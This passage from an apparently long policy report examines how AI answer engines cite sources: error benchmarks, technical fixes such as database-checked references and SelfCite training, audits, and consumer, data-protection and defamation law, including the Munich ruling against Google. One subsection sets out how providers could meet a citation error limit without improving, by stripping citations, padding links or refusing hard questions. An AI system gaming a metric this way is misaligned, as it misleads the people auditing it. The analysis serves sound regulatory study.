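In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call a product acceptable if fewer than 10% of its relevant statements lack support from any listed source and at least 90% of its citations are accurate. They based these fixed marks on interviews with users and their own sense of what was practical, without evidence that harm rises sharply at 10%. None of the five deep research agents they tested in August 2025 met either mark. GPT-5's came closest, with 12.5% of statements unsupported and 79% of citations accurate.

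In 2012 Canada's broadcasting regulator required captions on live television to match at least 95% of the spoken words. Two years later broadcasters reported that every English-language broadcaster was in breach (CRTC, 2019). The regulator suspended the requirement in 2016 while broadcasters, captioners and groups representing deaf viewers tested another measure, which accepts paraphrases that keep the meaning. Since March 2020 broadcasters have had to score at least 98 on the new measure, and they check two programmes a month, one of them news. The rule requires certified raters because raters with only three hours' training gave inconsistent scores in the trial.

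A citation regulator could apply this lesson by testing its measure on live products before making any pass mark binding. The Canadian rule also excuses isolated technical failures but not patterns of them, and the same distinction would suit AI products.

Comparing a provider with its rivals avoids setting a fixed pass mark, and automatic judges are fairly good at ranking whole systems. But if all the rivals are bad, the least bad one passes. Small differences are also hard to prove. If one product fails on 10% of 400 independent statements and another on 7%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points, so the two could be equally good.

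Human writers also make many citation errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 claims that medical texts credited to a reference. They estimate that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented the source in some way and that 8.0% did so seriously, usually because the source did not back the claim at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. By this estimate, AI products held to a 7% limit on statements with no support would have to do slightly better than medical authors do.

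This baseline depends on how errors are counted. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, put the total at 25.4%. Most of the drop since then comes from the new review's counting method, which allows for authors citing the same reference more than once. When the researchers applied this method to the old studies, they got 17.0%. The total also counts as errors some claims credited to a review article instead of the original research, which a support check would usually pass. A fair comparison would have the same raters check human and AI texts on the same subjects without knowing which was which.

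Even a reliable estimate of the human error rate would show only what rate is achievable, and wouldn't establish what rate is acceptable. A doctor reading a journal can more easily notice a bad citation than a patient reading a chatbot's answer, and one faulty answer may reach far more people.

The limit on citation errors could depend on the harm an error might do, which would support stricter limits in medicine and law. It could be 2% for drug doses and 10% for film trivia, for example. Canada sets different standards for different captioning tasks. Its 2026 rules for streaming services require 100% accuracy in captions for new pre-recorded originals but set no fixed standard for live programmes, according to Mondaq. Lower limits require larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 2%, an auditor would have to check about 150 independent statements and find no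 errors. For a 1% limit, the auditor would have to check about 300.

### Meeting the number without improving

Any limit on one measure gives providers a reason to improve that measure in the easiest way. Naboulsi trained a model to choose between answers using only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. The model ranked answers with more citations higher, so an evaluator like this would reward providers for adding unnecessary citations.

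Suppose a product answers 100 questions with one statement and one citation each, and 10 of the citations give no support. The rule limits the share of cited statements that none of their sources support, which starts at 10%. The provider could lower it in several ways without finding a single better source for its original claims, or by adding links indiscriminately:

| What the provider does | Failure rate afterwards | Measure that reveals it | Change in that measure |
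|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the citations from 40 doubtful statements, including 8 of the bad ones | 3.3% | Share of all statements with a supporting source | 90% to 58% |
| Adds two more links to every statement, which happen to support 7 of the 10 failures | 3% | Citation precision | 90% to 50%, if half of all the links give support |
| Adds 100 obvious statements with good sources | 5% | Share of statements that help answer the question | 100% to 50% |
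| Refuses 20 hard questions, including 8 it would have got wrong | 2.5% | Share of questions that get a supported answer | 90% to 78% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues offer further measures of padding. One is the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, which was 66% for You.com's research agent. Another is source necessity, which is the size of the smallest set of sources that would support everything the full list supports, divided by the number of sources listed. Perplexity's research agent scored 5.5%. A regulator should use source necessity with care, because it counts a second, independent source for the same fact as unnecessary, though a reader may value it.

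Refusals are the hardest to judge, since declining to answer is sometimes right. An audit can include questions that have no good answer, as Naboulsi's did, and report refusals on those separately from refusals on questions with readily available sources. A well-designed product would refuse mostly the questions with no good answer. Search engines complicate this because they can drop the AI answer and still show ordinary results, whereas a chatbot that refuses leaves users with nothing. Grossman and colleagues saw AI Overviews on only 8.1% of trending searches and suggest that this may be a deliberate safeguard.

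## What providers can do to make citations accurate

A provider that fails an audit can raise its score by hiding its weak citations or by improving them. Software can be designed to make some errors impossible, but the provider can only reduce the number of others.

### Linking only to retrieved pages

In the simplest technique, software gives each retrieved page a short identifier, the model cites pages only by those identifiers, and the software deletes any identifier it didn't assign. The model never writes a web address, so it can't invent one.

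Providers can check that each link matches a page their search engine has copied. This check costs very little and removes almost all fabricated links. A page can disappear after the search engine copies it, so the provider also has to test that each link still works. The model can also name a source in its prose, such as "a 2019 study by Harlow and Venn", without linking to anything, and software that checks only links will miss it.

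Anthropic's Citations feature for developers works in a similar way. Anthropic's documentation guaranteed "valid pointers" in May 2026. The November version drops that phrase but describes the same mechanism. Anthropic says in a separate developer guide that the feature will not cite documents or locations the developer did not supply.

Anthropic explains that when developers supply search results, each citation carries the source and title they provided. If a developer files an article under the wrong newspaper's name, every citation to it will credit the wrong newspaper, even if the pointer to the text is valid. Anthropic's citation feature also can't cite scanned documents that contain no readable text.

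Google sells a comparable feature that lets its Gemini models search the web. It returns a list of web sources, along with links connecting parts of the answer to those sources, and developers decide how to show them. Google Cloud lists the links as an optional field, so developers can't assume that every answer has them. According to Google, the model also determines whether a search would improve the answer, so some answers involve no retrieval.

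None of these companies guarantees that the cited source supports the sentence. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) tested Anthropic's feature soon after its launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five sets of questions about long documents, with GPT-4o judging the results. Citation precision averaged about 95%, meaning most citations were sound. Recall averaged only about 74%, even with some credit for partial support, meaning many statements had too little backing. Anthropic's newer models may do better.

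### Copying references from a database

References to academic works need a different remedy, because models often find the right paper but get its details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* measured this in April 2026. BibTeX is a format for storing reference details, which writing software turns into a bibliography. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers.

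The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions or near misses, and the models invented only 1.8% of the details. Accuracy fell from 92.7% for well-known papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although the models almost always searched for the recent ones. The researchers suspect that a model often finds the paper and then writes the details from memory instead of copying them.

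Their remedy is a small program called clibib, which they tested in four steps:

1. The model writes an entry with the help of web search.
2. Clibib looks up the paper's web address, DOI or title in a service that draws on Crossref, PubMed and other databases. No language model takes part in this step.
3. Software compares the two titles and rejects the database record if they share too few words.
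4. The model receives both entries and replaces its own details with the database's, keeping its own only where the record has a gap.

The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct. That figure was 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude had to search and use clibib in a single process.

The 78.3% figure is probably too optimistic for a real product. In the four-step test, clibib took the address or DOI from the researchers' own records, so it started with the right paper. In the single process, the models had to identify the paper themselves, and a database can't help much if the model looks up the wrong work. Clibib corrected 49% of missing details in that process, but only 18% of invented details and 15% of those that belonged to a different paper.

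A provider could go further and display exported records instead of letting the model retype them. In a test by Szeider that the study cites, software that exported records directly from a computer science database produced perfect entries for 82.7% of papers, compared with 28.2% for a model with web search. A chatbot that showed only exported records could not have displayed the invented article by Harlow and Venn. It would also omit some real works, since clibib found nothing in about 11% of its lookups in the single process, and in 18% of those for papers on AI.

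### Quoting first, checking afterwards

A provider can reduce unsupported citations by having the system pick out relevant passages before it writes. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a strict version called deterministic quoting, in which software copies each quotation from the source so that the model can't alter it. The quotation will be accurate, but it may still be irrelevant or out of context.

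A provider can also check each statement after the model writes it and revise the ones that fail. *C²-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of both kinds on one small open model, Llama3-8B. The scores are averages over three sets of questions.

| Method | Citation F1 | Score for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from the documents | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Extract short passages, then answer | 48.5 | 11.6 |
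| Select content, plan each sentence, then write | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Write, evaluate the answer, then revise it | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Write, look for support for each sentence, and rewrite until all have it | 29.6 | 15.3 |

Extracting passages first made the citations much better, but it roughly halved the score for correct answers, perhaps because the extracts left out facts the model needed. Both revision methods produced worse citations than answering directly. A small model may be too weak to judge and repair its own work, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems. Still, a provider can't claim to have improved its citations merely because it added a checking step.

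The benefit of checking depends on what the checker can detect. Suppose an answer engine produces 1,000 cited statements, 100 of them unsupported. Its checker catches 85% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 8% of the sound ones, and the provider deletes everything the checker flags. That removes 85 unsupported statements and 72 sound ones. Of the 843 left, 15 are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.8%.

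The checker will do much worse if the bad citations all lead to pages on the right topic. Goo and colleagues' checker caught only 37% of such cases. At that rate, 63 unsupported statements would remain among 891, an error rate of about 7%, and the provider would still have deleted 72 good statements. A regulator that used the same checker would find almost none of the remaining errors, because the checker had already missed them.

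A system that lacks an adequate source for a statement can delete the statement, keep it without a citation, or decline to answer. All three depend on the system detecting that its documents are inadequate. Huang and colleagues tested a small model that could reject the retrieved documents and fall back on a version trained to use its memory as well. This raised the share of correct answers from 19.8% to 32.9% when retrieval was poor, and made almost no difference when retrieval was good. When the documents led to a wrong answer but memory alone would have given the right one, the system seldom detected the problem and was right only 6% of the time.

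### Training a model to cite better

Chuang and colleagues' method, SelfCite, teaches a model to choose better citations without human labels. It scores a citation by asking how well the model could have written the statement from the cited passages alone, and how well it could have done without them:

reward = log(probability with only the cited passages) − log(probability with everything else)

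Take the earlier sentence about the harms of too much simvastatin, where source C backs the muscle pain, D backs the kidney damage, and E backs neither. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Citation | Probability with only the cited passages | Probability with everything else | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| C and D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| C, D and E | 0.38 | 0.05 | 2.03 |

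The reward favours citing C and D together. It penalises citing the useless source E only slightly, so the researchers also limited the length of citations.

The system draws ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then used 2,000 documents and questions to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to cite, to prefer these improved citations to its original ones. Together, the training and the choice among ten candidates raised average precision from about 85% to 88% and recall from about 70% to 76%. The share of citations that gave no help therefore fell from about 15% to 12%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

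During training, the higher-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn simply to cite more text. The researchers prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the higher-scoring ones. Without this correction, precision on one set of questions fell from 78% to 63%.

Like other tests that remove passages, the reward is little help in showing whether the model used a passage when the model could have produced the fact from its training. The researchers want citations to name the passages that the model used, but they used GPT-4o to check only whether the passages supported the statements. The results are therefore evidence of better support but not of faithfulness.

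Most models represent a numbered citation marker as a generic symbol. C²-Cite instead represents each document's marker as the average of the numerical representations of all the words in that document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether an ordinary word or a citation should come next. If a citation should, the system compares the model's current state with each document's average and cites the closest match.

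In Yu and colleagues' tests, C²-Cite scored 53.2 for citation F1 and 24.3 for correct answers, compared with 50.3 and 20.7 for the best earlier method. But an average may capture a document's topic better than its specific claims. Two leaflets that give different durations for the effect of grapefruit juice would have almost the same average, and later checks are also likely to miss this kind of mistake.

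### Answers given without retrieval

When a system retrieves no pages, it has no list of sources to cite from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang and colleagues trained models to name documents from their training data. They generated practice questions that went from a document's title to its facts and from facts to titles.

Citation precision for the 7-billion-parameter model was 24–33% across four sets of questions, compared with 2–24% from simply adding the title to the end of each document. A model twice the size reached 31–41%, so most of its citations were still wrong, even though software limited it to real titles.

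The longest training run took 320 hours of computing on H200 chips, which would cost less than $1,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The simpler method took 43 hours. But the collection held only about 390 million tokens, or word fragments. If computing time grew in proportion, training on a collection 10,000 times as large would take 3.2 million hours and cost nearly $10 million, and a larger model would cost more. The training adds no cost per question, whereas a standard retrieval method needed about 130 times as much input text for each one.

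Training on a narrow collection can also erase some of what a model learned earlier. One model's accuracy on a trivia test fell from 56.0% to 50.5% after researchers trained it only on fictional documents. Accuracy fell almost as much when they trained it on the same documents without titles, so the narrow collection caused most of the drop, rather than the citations.

A provider has more dependable options today. It can run a search whenever an answer needs a source, or show only references that match a database record. A match shows only that the work exists, since nobody has checked it against the answer. The provider can also omit references and label the answer as written without consulting sources. This label is much easier to verify than a claim about which sentences came from memory, because the provider's logs record whether a search took place.

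### What the techniques cost

Checking citations after the answer is written takes time, so a provider has to either hold the answer back until the check finishes or show it immediately and correct it while the user is reading. SelfCite also slows the answer when it chooses among ten candidate citations for each statement. On average, about five of the ten were different, and scoring each different candidate takes two runs, so each statement needs roughly ten runs. Training alone achieved most of the improvement without this delay.

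The cost of checking citations depends on how many a service shows. If each check costs a tenth of a cent, checking ten million citations a day would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but a small company might not. A provider could save money by checking only medical, legal and financial answers, or by using a small checker, since Goo and colleagues found that a large commercial model had no clear advantage.

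These measures also have drawbacks for users. Checks can remove good statements by mistake, along with real references that are missing from databases. Longer citations are slower to read. When Chuang and colleagues always chose the longest candidate, citations became about two-thirds longer. On one set of questions, recall rose from 61% to 67% but precision fell from 78% to 74%. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on answers with citations answered less accurately than one trained on the same material without them.

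### What "reasonable steps" could demand

| Error | Best available step | What is likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented link | Choose links from retrieved pages and test them | Very few, mostly pages that later disappear |
| Altered quotation | Let software copy the words | Quotations out of context |
| Invented academic reference | Show only records exported from a database | Real records of the wrong work |
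| Source that does not support the statement | Train the model, check each statement, and remove failures | A substantial share, especially when the page is on the right topic |
| Source the model did not use | Train with rewards such as SelfCite's | An unknown share |
| Wrong source for an answer from memory | Search first, or show no source | Few if the provider does this, most if the model has to name its training data |

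A regulator could reasonably expect providers to nearly eliminate the first three errors, because inexpensive remedies already exist. Incomplete coverage would be a fair excuse for omitting a reference but not for inventing one, so if an audit found ten invented links among 1,000, the provider would have to explain why its software let the model write links at all.

The duty on unsupported statements has to cover both effort and results. The provider could run the same 400 questions with its checker on and off, and have people grade both sets of answers without knowing which is which. Suppose the checker cuts unsupported statements from 12% to 5% and adds half a second of delay. A provider would struggle to call it reasonable to leave the checker off for questions about drug doses, though it might defend doing so for film trivia. The regulator should ask for results from the live product,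 since most published evidence comes from small models.

A requirement to take reasonable steps could bar providers from promising users that they will name the training documents behind an answer, or that every cited page will support the sentence citing it. It could not yet require providers to do either of these things.

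## Choosing how a regulator verifies and sanctions

A provider is unlikely to disclose that it has left its citation checker switched off. A regulator can find out in several ways, each of which catches different faults: demanding an explanation or figures, sending in auditors, collecting complaints, testing the product before release, or letting injured parties sue.

### What each instrument can find

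| Instrument | What it can reveal | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published explanation | Whether the provider has a process | None | Some of the provider's staff time |
| Published error rate | How often citations fail, by the provider's count | The provider's own data | Regular checking by people |
| Independent audit | How often citations fail, by an outsider's count | Answers and cited pages, plus internal records to examine safeguards | Auditors' fees |
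| Complaints and correction | Errors that somebody noticed | A saved answer and the cited page | Staff to handle each complaint |
| Certification before release | Faults in the version tested | A test copy of the product | New tests after each major update |
| Liability after harm | Errors that hurt someone able to sue | Whatever the claimant saved or a court orders | Legal fees |

The CMA relies mainly on explanations from providers, which cost little and reveal few secrets. A process can work badly even when the provider's description of it sounds excellent, but the regulator can test a description that is public. If a provider wrote that it compares every citation with the cited page, and an audit found hundreds of irrelevant links, the provider would have to explain the difference.

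Publishers also want figures. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* to the CMA's draft asked for the number of times Google cites the Guardian's articles and the number of different pages it credits. These figures would not show how often the citations are correct. Google has objected that publishing factuality figures would help rivals and bad actors, and the same objections would probably apply to citation error rates. A regulator could answer most of these objections by publishing one overall error rate for each large provider, measured in the same way.

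A complaints process finds errors that a random sample would probably miss. Guardian Media Group wants one that works in real time, partly because no English precedent clearly settles who is liable for false AI overviews. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for more than 2,200 publishers, also wants publishers to be able to switch off AI summaries of their reporting during fast-moving news events. The main objection to a complaints process is the number of complaints it could attract. If a provider accepted only complaints that included a saved answer and named the disputed sentence, each would require one comparison. At four minutes each, 10,000 complaints a month would take 667 hours, which is the work of about four full-time staff.

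Neither publisher group asked for certification before release. Guardian Media Group came closest by proposing that Google disclose new AI products 30 days before any launch or trial, but the purpose was to give publishers time to set their opt-outs. Certification is poorly suited to an AI search tool, which changes with every model update and every new web page. A regulator could instead certify one safeguard, such as the filter that blocks links to pages the system never retrieved, and retest it after major changes.

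Liability appeals to people who have been harmed because it can get them a court order or compensation. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. One response is to make providers liable only if they fail to correct a reported error.

### The case for outside auditors

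The News/Media Alliance and Guardian Media Group argued that Google should not assess its own compliance. The CMA's draft included one independent audit at the start, and both wanted audits to continue after that. The Alliance wanted the CMA to appoint a group of experts, Google to pay them, and the public to see the results. It also wanted independent experts to lead the six-monthly compliance reports that the draft left to Google.

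UK law lets either the CMA or the company nominate the "skilled person" who carries out such work. Guardian Media Group urged the CMA to make the appointment itself and choose someone with a record of auditing algorithms. It cited audits of casino games and credit scores as precedents for examining secret systems.

OpenAttribution's *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) draws on the history of online advertising, where platforms spent years certifying their own figures on how many people saw an advert and how much traffic was fraudulent. According to OpenAttribution, advertisers trusted the figures only once outsiders could verify them.

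These are good arguments for independence, but the publishers' proposed audits might not have examined citations. Both groups asked auditors to check whether Google secretly combines data and how often searches end without a click. A regulator that wants to know how accurate citations are has to include that question in the auditor's instructions.

A basic audit of whether cited sources support an AI's statements would be cheap for a large provider. If two people each spent four minutes on each of 4,000 statements, at £60 an hour per person, the reading would take about 533 hours in total and cost £32,000. Even if supervision, data collection and disputes multiplied this by ten, the cost would be trivial for Google, whose 2025 revenue the Alliance puts at over $400 billion.

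The same £320,000 would take more than 6% of a company's revenue if it earned £5 million. Compulsory audits could therefore protect large providers from small competitors. Auditing Google alone would burden one company and leave its rivals' records unknown. A regulator could exempt small providers and run the same outside test on every large product. It could read public answers and their sources without permission, but it might need legal authority to collect them automatically.

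Trade secrets are a weak objection to this kind of test, because it uses only what users can see. They matter more when auditors examine safeguards or retrieval records. Guardian Media Group accepts that Google can't publish its ranking signals or their weights because spammers could exploit them, so it proposes confidential outside auditing. The auditor could publish the error rate and the method while keeping the test questions and internal records private.

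Gaming by the provider is harder to prevent. The News/Media Alliance warned that mandatory attribution could lead Google to avoid drawing openly on publishers' work and instead produce "generic outputs supported by fine-tuning" (further training that adapts a model). Google would then give fewer citations that could be wrong. Auditors can detect this by also counting statements without a source.

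### Whether auditors could measure contribution

OpenAttribution, which develops open-source measurement tools, wants Google to report how much each source influenced an answer. It argues that a citation count can't distinguish the main source from a footnote, or a page cited with approval from one cited to contradict it. It says its prototype shows that scoring influence is feasible, though nobody has deployed the prototype at production scale. It considers attribution to training data infeasible at that scale.

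OpenAttribution also calls attribution "straightforward for grounding", which is true only in the sense that a provider can easily record which pages it retrieved, cited and displayed. OpenAttribution wants Google to release these records, along with data on users' engagement, so that outsiders can compute their own scores. The records would show that the model had access to the lecture notes before it wrote about the gut enzyme, but not whether the notes affected the sentence. Tests that remove passages can't reliably show that either.

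Contribution scores might still help publishers negotiate payment, because both sides can agree to use an imperfect formula. But a regulator imposing a fine would have to defend that formula against a provider motivated to challenge it. The raw records would be more useful to a regulator, who could use them to prove that a provider cited a page its system never opened.

Microsoft has already shown that large search companies can report some of this data. In February 2026 it began telling website owners how often its Copilot assistant and Bing's AI summaries cite their pages. According to OpenAttribution, the tool does not report clicks.

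### Consumer protection law

A regulator can use existing consumer law against a provider that makes false claims about its citations. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices. Its recent case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows how it treats accuracy claims.

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). The FTC alleged that the company had trained or adapted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

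The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose maker advertised that "98% of citations support the answer". The FTC would have to show that the claim was misleading or that the company lacked evidence for it, but not that a bad citation harmed any particular user. This approach can even cover faithfulness, because a provider that promises to show "the sources we used" needs evidence that it does. But a provider can avoid such a case by promising nothing, and a warning that answers may contain mistakes makes deception harder to prove.

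Italy used consumer law to obtain such warnings. On 30 April 2026 AGCM (2026), the country's competition and consumer authority, announced commitments from the makers of the chatbot services DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI. Users now see permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window. Nova AI must also explain that it only provides access to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers.

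The AGCM closed all three cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports. The commitments are binding, and The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies have 120 days to comply before they could be fined.

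DeepSeek argued that no method eliminates all hallucinations and that it was meeting its duty of care by improving its training data and using retrieval, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The AGCM accepted that current technology can't prevent all hallucinations, but still got DeepSeek to commit to investing in reducing them. That was a sensible response to DeepSeek's argument. Warnings don't make citations more accurate, and a regulator would need to measure hallucinations before and after DeepSeek's investment to know whether it worked.

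### Platform and data protection rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to public health and civic debate. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Act does not require each citation to support its sentence. The Commission could argue that widespread false sourcing of medical answers is a systemic risk, but it would have to show inadequate precautions and a pattern of errors, not just one misquoted leaflet. The audit rule is a useful precedent for publishers' proposals, but it lets the search engine hire its own auditor, a weakness the publishers wanted to avoid.

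The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to an individual. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Crediting an invented article to a real researcher can breach this requirement, because the reference is a false statement about that person. The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

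In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority based on the accuracy principle. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children, and the false story included true details about his family. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to correct its model and to fine the company. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by then because it could search the web, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

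The GDPR does not protect companies' data as such, so a hospital misquoted by a chatbot can't use this route. A reader who followed a bad citation about simvastatin can't use it either, because the statement concerns a drug, not a person.

### Lawsuits over AI answers

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, did something close to a support check when it ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. When someone searched for a German publisher's name with the word for a scam, the AI Overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps. A second search produced claims that customers had received invoices for services after phone calls they could not remember. Both answers cited a law firm's warning, which was about a different business and did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the two businesses.

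Google argued that its links showed users where the information came from and let them check it. The court replied that users' ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that readers have little reason to check an answer that looks complete. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not use the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that merely host other people's material.

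The court also found that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners. It suggested that the duty to make this comparison might begin only when someone reports a problem, but it would not limit that duty to obvious violations. This supports a correction rule for citations, because a human checker makes the same comparison the court expected of Google.

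The publisher had complained to Google by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publisher then used. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February still produced a similar answer. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

Later overviews no longer contained the disputed claims and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The court still granted an injunction because the claims could return. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The ruling is preliminary, and Tech Times reported in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) that the company would appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but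 the court's theory of liability unusual.

A Berlin court took a different view four days later. A perfume company had sued Google over AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to their sellers. The court rejected the company's trademark and unfair-competition claims. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the judges noted that every statement had a link to a matching search result and that users would see the overview as information drawn from other websites.

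Grünecker presents the two rulings as markedly different views of a search engine's role, while SKW Schwarz argues that they need not conflict. SKW Schwarz's reading is more persuasive because the Berlin case involved another area of law and text that matched its sources. If other courts follow both rulings, providers will have a financial reason to keep answers close to the pages they cite.

To win this kind of case, a claimant must show more than an error about the source. In 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a claim by plastic surgeons over a Google AI Overview about medical procedures. PPC Land reports that the court did not find the text false when read in full, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect overviews.

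American claimants have also struggled. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the journalist's disbelief. It also found no proof of fault or damage. A Munich court, by contrast, rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers.

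Two American suits against Google also concern false AI statements. The solar company Wolf River Electric filed one in March 2025, and the activist Robby Starbuck filed the other in October. Filing a suit does not establish liability. Encyclopaedia Britannica's September 2025 suit against Perplexity is closer to misattribution. Britannica alleges that Perplexity misled users about the source of invented content by attaching Britannica's name to it. Unlike defamation, this theory could help a publisher even when the false statement is harmless, such as the claim about how long grapefruit juice's effect lasts.

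### Training records and medical software

The proposed TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. An owner who believed in good faith that this had happened could ask a federal court's clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over either copies of the works or records that identify them. If the developer refused, a court could presume that the developer had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

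With a subpoena, the school of pharmacy could learn that its lecture notes were in the training data, but not whether the chatbot's sentence about the enzyme came from them. The bill would therefore help with copyright claims but add little to a case about a particular citation. Developers can object that the subpoenaed records would reveal valuable choices about training data, though a court could restrict who sees them.

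US medical software law comes closer to a citation duty. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a hospital tool tells a doctor to halve a patient's dose of simvastatin and cites a guideline. If the guideline supports the advice, the citation helps the doctor review it. If the guideline does not exist, the maker will struggle to show that its tool meets the condition for the exemption. Losing the exemption is itself a sanction, because the product may then need the regulator's authorisation before sale.

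This approach puts the burden on the company that wants the exemption, but it sets no error rate for citations. It also covers only advice to professionals, so patients using a general chatbot get no equivalent right to review the basis for its advice.

### One complaint from start to finish

In a fictional case, a law requires providers to take reasonable steps to cite only pages that support their statements, and to correct a reported error within five working days. A hospital finds that an AI search tool cites the hospital's leaflet for the claim that the effect of one glass of grapefruit juice can last for more than a day.

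1. The hospital sends the regulator a screenshot, the exact question, the time and a copy of the leaflet. The regulator asks the question 20 times and sees the same citation six times.
2. The regulator asks the provider to point to a sentence in the leaflet that supports the claim. The provider can't find one, and it blocks the citation for that question.
3. Ten working days later, the regulator tries five other wordings, 20 times each. The citation appears in 15 of the 100 answers, so the provider has not corrected the error.
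4. The regulator demands internal records. They show that the provider had tested a checker that cut unsupported statements from 12% to 5%, then left it off to save £2 million a year.
5. The regulator orders the provider to switch the checker on and imposes a fine.

The fine has to exceed what the provider gained, after allowing for the chance that nobody would have caught it:

smallest deterrent fine = gain from the breach ÷ chance of detection

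If a breach has a one-in-four chance of being detected in a year, the fine must exceed £8 million for each year the breach lasts. Munich's maximum of €250,000 looks small by comparison, although it applies to each violation and a provider could commit many.

Proof of support could fail at several points. Without the screenshot, the hospital might be unable to show that the answer appeared. The Munich publisher produced emails with the overviews attached and a printout of the results page, and the court accepted them. If the leaflet said that the effect "lingers", careful readers could disagree about whether it supported the claim. If the provider had no checker to switch on and knew of no other useful remedy, the bad citation might not breach the duty to take reasonable steps, but the provider would still have to correct it.

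The burden of proof can also decide the outcome. In the Munich case, Google had to show that several damaging claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. But the court did not consider it damaging to say that the publisher worked with a debt collector, so the publisher had to disprove that claim. It failed because its sworn statement did not address the claim. A citation law could avoid this difficulty by requiring the provider to identify the supporting passage.

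Now suppose the law also requires providers to cite only pages that the model used, and the regulator investigates the citation to the lecture notes. The first problem is finding someone to complain. The school of pharmacy has little reason to, since it received credit for a correct statement, and whoever wrote the material the model relied on can't tell that they should have received the credit instead.

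The provider's records show that its system retrieved the notes before the model wrote the sentence. The regulator has the provider remove the notes and repeat the question 20 times, and the model writes the same sentence 19 times. This shows that the model did not need the notes, but it may still have used them in the original answer. The regulator then changes the enzyme's name in the notes, and the model keeps the correct name. The provider replies that the model read the altered notes and corrected an obvious mistake. The regulator cannot prove its case unless it can reliably rule out this explanation.

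The Munich court avoided this problem. It inferred that the claim about phone calls came from the law firm's article, because the overview linked to the article and the content matched. Google's liability did not depend on that inference. Wherever the model had found the claim, the article could not support it, because the article was about another business.

The regulator could still win a narrower case if the records showed that the system retrieved the notes only after the model had written the sentence. In that case, the notes could not have been a source for the sentence unless the model had learned from them in training.

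## Duties on the people who use AI-generated citations

If the duty falls on the person who relies on a model's answer, nobody has to work out which sources the model used. A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for every citation in it, whether the citation came from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing AI-invented cases since 2023, and some scientific publishers now penalise authors.

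### Why these duties are easier to enforce

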